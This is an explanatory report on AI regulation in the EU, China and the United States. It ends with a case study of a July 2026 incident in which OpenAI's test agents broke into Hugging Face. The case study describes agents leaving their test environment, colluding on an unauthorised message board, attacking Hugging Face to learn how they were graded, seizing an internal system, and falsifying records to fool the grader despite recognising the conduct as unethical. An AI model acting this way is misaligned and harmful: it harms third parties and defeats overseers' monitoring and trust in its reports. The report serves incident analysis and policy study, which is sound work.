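The act classes software that judges people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its maker, which the act calls the provider, will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and design the software so that people can oversee it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up the authorities they needed. The European Union therefore postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for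 AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

European standards organisations write the technical standards at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a provider who follows an officially published standard meets the requirements it covers. This gives the standards more legal force than the code of practice for general-purpose models, so it matters more who writes them. Companies that help write a standard may later use it as proof that they behaved well, as employers have done with their grievance procedures.

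Who checks the program depends on its purpose:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Loan scoring, hiring and most other listed uses | The provider itself |
| Biometric systems such as face recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied the standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Biometric systems for police or immigration authorities | A public authority takes the notified body's place |
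| AI in a medical device | Whoever the medical-device law requires, often a notified body |

The software company therefore assesses its own loan program, even though a biased program could wrongly refuse loans to thousands of people. *Article 43* allows the European Commission to require outside assessment for such systems later, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies are available. A shortage of assessors is a practical reason to let companies assess their own products, but it doesn't make their judgement more reliable.

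A provider that needs a notified body can usually choose any qualified one. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, much as the certifier did in the PIP breast implant case. For AI in products such as medical devices, the July amendments let existing notified bodies assess the AI as well, but those bodies must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028. This avoids a bottleneck, though a body experienced with X-ray machines may be new to testing the software that reads the images.

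The bank also has duties, mainly under Article 26 of the act. It must follow the provider's instructions, give competent staff the authority to oversee the program, watch for problems and keep the program's automatic records for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it uses the program, and someone who is refused a loan can ask what part the program played. Before first use, the bank must assess how the program could affect people's fundamental rights and send the results to the authority that supervises it. The Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

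A bank's financial regulator will normally supervise the bank's use of the program. For other high-risk systems, each country appoints its own authorities, and many were slow to do so. The deadline for naming a single contact point was August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had named one, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

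The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises most AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model, such as a frontier developer's own chatbot. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that too. The Commission may then have to investigate a product it has already assessed, and a serious fault would embarrass both the part that assessed the product and the part that supervises it.

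### Who has to help whom

The company behind the loan program may know little about how the frontier developer trained the underlying model. The amended act requires the two to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the developer will provide. Such agreements could supply some of the information that bank examiners in the United States lack when they ask about a model the bank didn't build.

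The act is weaker if the bank adapts a general chatbot to score loans instead of using a specialist. The bank then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's maker must supply documents, explain known weaknesses and allow testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the chatbot's terms could leave the bank responsible for a system that it can't properly examine. The exemption is reasonable for a maker that never wanted its product used for lending, but it gives every maker a reason to add such a sentence.

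People who suffer harm mostly have to rely on national courts. A revised EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. People injured by a faulty AI system won't have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. An applicant wrongly refused by the loan program would therefore need another claim, such as discrimination.

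### Filing before release in China

China's main rules for chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which seven government agencies issued in 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The process usually runs like this:

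1. The company, or a firm it hires, tests the service and writes a security assessment.
2. The company sends the assessment to the CAC's provincial office, with information about its training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials review the documents, may test the service themselves, and pass the case to the central CAC.
4. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list and the company can launch.

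By March 2025 the CAC had listed 346 services. A company that builds its service on a model that has already been through the process can usually complete a simpler local registration instead.

Chinese law calls this a filing, but in practice it works much like a licence, because a company must complete it before it can lawfully offer the service to the public. Neither the EU nor the United States has an equivalent for general-purpose models.

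The tests are also unusually specific. A technical document from February 2024, which companies have used to prepare their filings, requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers must draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the service's answers must be acceptable. If 900 of 1,000 answers pass, the true rate is probably between 88% and 92%, a much narrower range than the one from ten attempts in the hacking example. The EU's AI Act sets no minimum sample size.

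The document's precise numbers don't make its test the right one. It lists 31 risks, including discrimination, infringement of people's rights and content that conflicts with "core socialist values", and mainly covers what a service tells people. A model could pass even if it were good at breaking into a power company's network. The test could also count a truthful answer about a politically sensitive event as a failure.

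The Interim Measures also don't apply while a company develops a model or uses it without offering it to the public in mainland China. A powerful model that only the developer's own engineers use can therefore stay outside the filing process.

Chinese regulators can warn a company, order it to correct a problem or suspend its service. Courts handle compensation. In 2024, for example, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) because its image service had generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without permission.

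### The roles in Framework 2.0

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers some of the risks that the filings largely omit, including loss of human control and help with weapons. China's national cyber emergency centre and a committee that writes cybersecurity standards published it in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. The framework gives separate advice for developing models, building and deploying applications, running them, and using them. It also proposes grading a system's risk by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

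In the hacking example, the developer would test what the model can do and build safeguards. A company that put the model into a security product would limit what the product could reach, and whoever ran the product would monitor it and respond to incidents. This division resembles the EU's distinction between providers and deployers, but the framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own.

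It may still influence binding rules, because the standards committee that helped publish it also wrote the technical document that companies use for their filings. Chinese AI companies also help write standards, so the state doesn't do all of this work itself.

### The state as investor, funder and customer

China's government has other ways to influence AI companies. Cheng and Lim (2025) examine it as an investor, a regulator and a customer in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*. They use company constitutions, procurement contracts, official documents, case studies and ownership figures they collected by hand for 15 companies that the government designated as AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019, including Baidu, Tencent and Huawei.

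State bodies owned an average of 6.17% of these companies on 16 December 2024. Ten of the 15 had no state shareholding, and the surveillance company Hikvision had the largest, at 41.6%. Without Hikvision, the average falls to about 3.6%. Cheng and Lim conclude that the state is usually a shareholder without control, but they count iFlytek and the insurer Ping An as state-controlled in one passage and describe the state's stakes in both as non-controlling in another.

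Chinese state bodies can influence companies through small stakes. The state-owned phone company China Mobile held about 12% of iFlytek, which makes speech software, and had a seat on its board and on a committee that advises on strategy. State bodies also hold "golden shares", often about 1% of a company, which can carry a veto over investments and the appointment of executives. A fund that the CAC controls has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. The CAC also decides whether Tencent's and Alibaba's chatbots can launch, so it has a financial interest in parts of the groups it regulates.

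The ownership figures miss such stakes because Cheng and Lim generally counted shares only in each group's parent company. Their table lists Tencent, for example, as having no state ownership. The figures are good evidence that the state rarely owns these companies outright, but weak evidence about how much it can influence them. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents don't reveal every form of influence.

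Local governments also rely heavily on financial incentives. Shenzhen set aside up to 500 million yuan (about $69 million) a year for research and training AI models, while Guizhou attracted data centres with cheap electricity and land. Officials compete to host successful companies, partly because the Communist Party considers local growth and technological progress when deciding whom to promote.

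Some Chinese officials have also been flexible about rules. In 2022 the city of Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis on public roads, although China had no national law on who would be liable for a crash. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of them there, and one hit a pedestrian that year. In Shenzhen, the delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in 2021, two years before the national aviation regulator formally approved its service.

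Cheng and Lim see these cases as evidence that local governments steer companies more through support than through coercion. The cases show that local governments do use support to steer companies, but the study doesn't compare how much companies respond to subsidies with how much they respond to orders or fear of punishment. Taxis and drones are also a poor basis for conclusions about chatbots, which the central government controls more firmly through the filing process.

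Cheng and Lim argue that contracts and regulations restrict how the state, as a customer, can share its enormous stores of data with AI companies, and that the companies often prefer public data, their own data or computer-generated data.

### When the regulator has a stake

A government that funds, buys from or promotes a company has reasons to overlook its failings. A fine reduces the value of any shares the government holds. Suspending a model may interrupt the work of agencies that use it. An official who has spent years attracting a company won't want to announce that its product is unsafe.

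The United States has the same problem. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department includes the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the June 2026 executive order covers. The department needs to know whether a model is dangerous, but also wants to use the most capable models as soon as possible.

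The EU's AI Office both promotes and regulates AI. Its new lead scientific adviser will work on innovation and adoption as well as on testing models. The conflict between these roles is probably milder for frontier models, because most of their developers are American and the EU has less of its own money and prestige at stake. It could be sharper in a case against a European company.

These ties also have advantages. A director on a company's board may hear about a problem long before an inspector would, and a large customer can demand safety tests that no law requires. Governments could keep some of these benefits by publishing what they own and buy, and by giving enforcement to an agency that is involved in neither. In China, by contrast, the internet regulator controls an investment fund.

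### How scholars classify the three systems

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, in *Digital Empires* (2023), calls the American approach market-driven, the European one rights-driven and the Chinese one state-driven. Cheng and Lim object that "state-driven" hides how much Chinese companies bargain with officials and influence the rules. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, used his seat on a national political advisory body to ask for policies that would help driverless cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily. Another legal scholar, Angela Huyue Zhang, argues that China's AI rules also signal to companies that the state intends to support them.

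The disagreement is partly about what the label should describe. Bradford's label describes whose aims the system serves, while Cheng and Lim study how officials get companies to cooperate. A government can pursue its own aims with subsidies as well as with orders, so both could be right.

The label "rights-driven" fits the EU's rules for the bank better than its rules for the frontier developer. Applicants can ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank must consider their rights, but the procedures for approving high-risk systems come from product safety law. For frontier models, the EU relies on supervision and on thresholds that developers choose.

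All three systems, like those of other countries, have trouble checking what companies tell them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at evaluating models and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Because the report relied on public information, a country that tests models in secret would look less prepared than it is. The contributors included staff of Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, but the co-leads weren't all Chinese, and one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also chairs the EU's Scientific Panel.

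Qiao and colleagues want each party's responsibility to match what it can control, what it knows and how it can respond. The three systems currently assign the six jobs as follows.

| Job | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the limits | Developers, in their own frameworks | Developers for general-purpose models; law and standards for high-risk systems | The state for what public services may produce; mostly companies for other risks |
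| Build the controls | Companies | Companies | Companies |
| Produce information | Developers; CAISI by agreement | Companies; the AI Office can demand more or run tests | Companies, in their filings |
| Check it | Attorneys general, invited evaluators and, from 2028, auditors in Illinois | AI Office for models; providers, notified bodies and national authorities for most high-risk systems | CAC, before public release |
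| Penalise failure | State attorneys general, through the courts | Commission and national authorities | CAC and other agencies |
| Compensate harm | Companies, if courts find them liable | Companies, under national and EU liability law | Companies, if courts find them liable |

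## One incident followed through every party: the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. The incident involved most of the parties that share responsibility for AI risk in the United States.

OpenAI was giving the agents hacking exercises to measure how capable its models were. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the exercises would show the models' full abilities, and it relied on an isolated test environment to contain the agents.

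Some of the exercises may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI graded the exercises. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most joined anyway. The attack didn't improve their scores, because the grading didn't work as they had assumed.

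The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, saw some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates up to 21 July come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent uses a message board and reaches the internet without permission | One OpenAI team |
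| 27 June | On-call staff trace a security alert to the hacking exercises and advise that the run needn't stop | OpenAI's security responders |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal system; the exercises resume on 7 July | Responders and their leaders, who don't grasp the importance of the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
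| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI, but only as a customer |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public, and state and federal officials at the latest |
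| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms for an outside investigation | METR and Redwood, who then see internal records |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | The public, in detail |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | The public learns of further alleged incidents |

OpenAI therefore had about six weeks of warnings before the break-in, and on 17 July it was asking Hugging Face about an attack by OpenAI's own agents. This account relies heavily on OpenAI's records, but the company had little reason to invent something so unflattering.

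### Setting limits and building controls

OpenAI decided how much danger its tests could create, and Hugging Face had no say in the risk they posed to it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to address internal use in their frameworks but lets them choose the limits. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, which offers little protection from a model OpenAI never plans to release. The stricter "Critical" level applies during development.

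OpenAI also built the controls. Before the incident, it used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these exercises. SB 53 requires the company to follow its published framework. Hugging Face had its own defences, and its security team detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Hugging Face announced the breach four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models.

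OpenAI has since shut down the research model, extended its monitoring and put its largest planned training run on hold. Staff are expected to pause an activity if it sets off one of the most severe alerts and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its usual safety governance process, which includes its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee, has reviewed its response.

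OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so catching this break-in would be weaker evidence that it could catch a different one. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert, correctly traced it to the exercises and let the run continue.

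### Producing information

Hugging Face and OpenAI produced nearly all the early information. Besides its 16 July announcement, Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack by the end of the month, with contributions from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). No AI law clearly required either company to disclose anything, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may have applied.

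At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI, however, considers it "far from clear" whether an incident like this would trigger a report under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect in July.

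California's duty covers frontier models whether or not the developer has released them, so an incident during internal testing isn't automatically exempt. The main obstacle to applying the duty here is that a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The damage also fell far short of the act's definition of a catastrophe.

The remaining ground is deception, which counts if a model deceives to get around controls and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified small parts of those records. They reasoned about how to fool the automated grader, not people. A lawyer for the state could argue that the grader was one of OpenAI's controls and that officials need to hear about such behaviour. OpenAI could reply that the agents were only trying to cheat on an exercise.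 METR published this evidence 16 days after the hearing, so the official's statement may not have taken it into account.

Even with a broader definition, the reporting deadline might have been too late. Suppose California had required a report within 15 days whenever agents got around the restrictions on a test. If OpenAI had counted from the sighting in late May, officials would have heard about it roughly a month before the attack. If it had counted from 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour limit, counted from 27 June, would have required a report by 30 June. Officials would then have had to recognise a danger that OpenAI's own responders had missed, but they could at least have asked why the exercises were still running.

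No federal law required companies to report such AI incidents, and the European Commission asked OpenAI for information only afterwards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily and then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed.

### Checking the information

METR and Redwood checked part of OpenAI's account at the company's invitation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, interviewed nine of its staff and analysed about 1,300 records of what agents had done and written. The visit was planned for two days, and OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, chosen for signs of the intrusion. It then twice invited the researchers back to study more data, and the final set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

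The investigation provides good evidence about what the agents did and how they reasoned. It provides much less evidence about how OpenAI managed them, because the agreed questions left out the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. They also excluded how the behaviour had developed in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The period under study ended on 13 July, before agents moved further into OpenAI's own systems. METR couldn't run the main model itself, and OpenAI redacted some information about how it had trained that model.

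No law required an outside investigation, so OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing one and for extending it. But the company chose the investigators, and their questions needed its agreement. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called for investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, and for legislation if companies refuse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

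California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could demand information without an invitation from OpenAI, and started investigating after the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the allegation is true, Bonta saw little that wasn't already public, while the investigators OpenAI invited saw over a thousand internal records.

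### Penalties and compensation

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November under California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers dangers to the community at large. Neither law was written for AI. The state wants civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from risky ones (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

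These remedies go well beyond SB 53's fines, so an attorney general can have more power under general law than under the law written for frontier developers. But general law lacks a clear standard, so a judge may have to decide how carefully a company should test a dangerous model, with little precedent to go on.

The two sides disagree on several points, and no court has yet decided any of them.

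| Point | What California alleges | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Could OpenAI have foreseen the attack? | It was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment | It resulted from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" |
| Did OpenAI act on the warnings? | It ignored or missed them | With hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response |
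| How did OpenAI find out? | By its own account, from Hugging Face | Its own alert of 19 July led it to contact Hugging Face about the attack |
| Was OpenAI honest about its safeguards? | It misled customers and the public | It has been transparent and takes the problem seriously |

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. In its technical report, it wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its shorter public account, it wrote "should have". "Should have" comes closer to admitting fault, but a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had acted unreasonably given what its staff knew at the time.

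The number of other incidents is also disputed. In late July, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). California alleges that OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests. The attorney general's office says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). OpenAI may have discovered many of the cases after July, or meant something narrower by "similar", so the figures alone don't show that the July statement was dishonest.

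OpenAI's main public defence is that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. There is good evidence that the problem is widespread. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped test environments to cheat. This evidence could help OpenAI in court if a judge measured its conduct against normal industry practice. But it would be a better reason to regulate every developer than to excuse OpenAI, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI's staff let the exercises continue after the alert of 27 June.

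Hugging Face stopped the attack and repaired its systems. The complaint's title doesn't list damages for Hugging Face among the remedies, so the company would probably need an agreement with OpenAI or its own lawsuit to recover its costs. Laws against hacking may not help much, because they usually require intent and OpenAI says no human directed the agents. A negligence claim would fit better. Hugging Face would have an easier case than most victims of AI-assisted attacks, because OpenAI has already acknowledged that its agents carried out the attack.

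### The same incident, told twice

A study of OpenAI's internal controls would focus on the test and the staff who ran it. OpenAI gave persistent agents exercises that some of them couldn't solve, and it didn't run its best monitoring software. A team saw a warning sign in May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't understand its importance. The rules weren't clear enough about when to escalate a concern and who could stop a run. The study would recommend monitoring every such test and clarifying those rules, much as OpenAI is now doing.

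Hugging Face carried the risk of a test it didn't know about. Before the attack, no law clearly required OpenAI to tell any official about the warnings. Afterwards, a state official judged that the incident fell below the reporting threshold, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on limited terms, and the attorney general turned to general law. A study of the relations among these parties would recommend a reporting duty that doesn't depend on someone getting hurt, and investigators whom the company can't choose or exclude.

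| Finding | Internal study | External study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring software didn't cover the exercises | Yes | Only because OpenAI disclosed it |
| Leaders missed the importance of what a team saw in May | Yes | Only because OpenAI disclosed it |
| Hugging Face had no say in the risk | No | Yes |
| The incident may have fallen outside every AI reporting law | No | Yes |
| The outside investigators couldn't examine OpenAI's safeguards | No | Yes |
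| Other developers had similar incidents | No | Yes |

Even an excellent internal study could miss the last four findings, because they concern other organisations or the law. The external study, by contrast, depends on OpenAI's candour for its first two findings. If OpenAI had published less, outsiders would have had only the attack itself to study.

The decision of 27 June matters to both internal and external studies. An internal study would examine what the on-call staff knew and what their instructions were, while an external one would examine whether they would have decided differently if letting the run continue had meant explaining the decision to an official within three days. OpenAI hasn't fully explained the decision, and METR's inquiry didn't cover it. California's suit might bring out an explanation, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over internal messages and make its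 staff testify.
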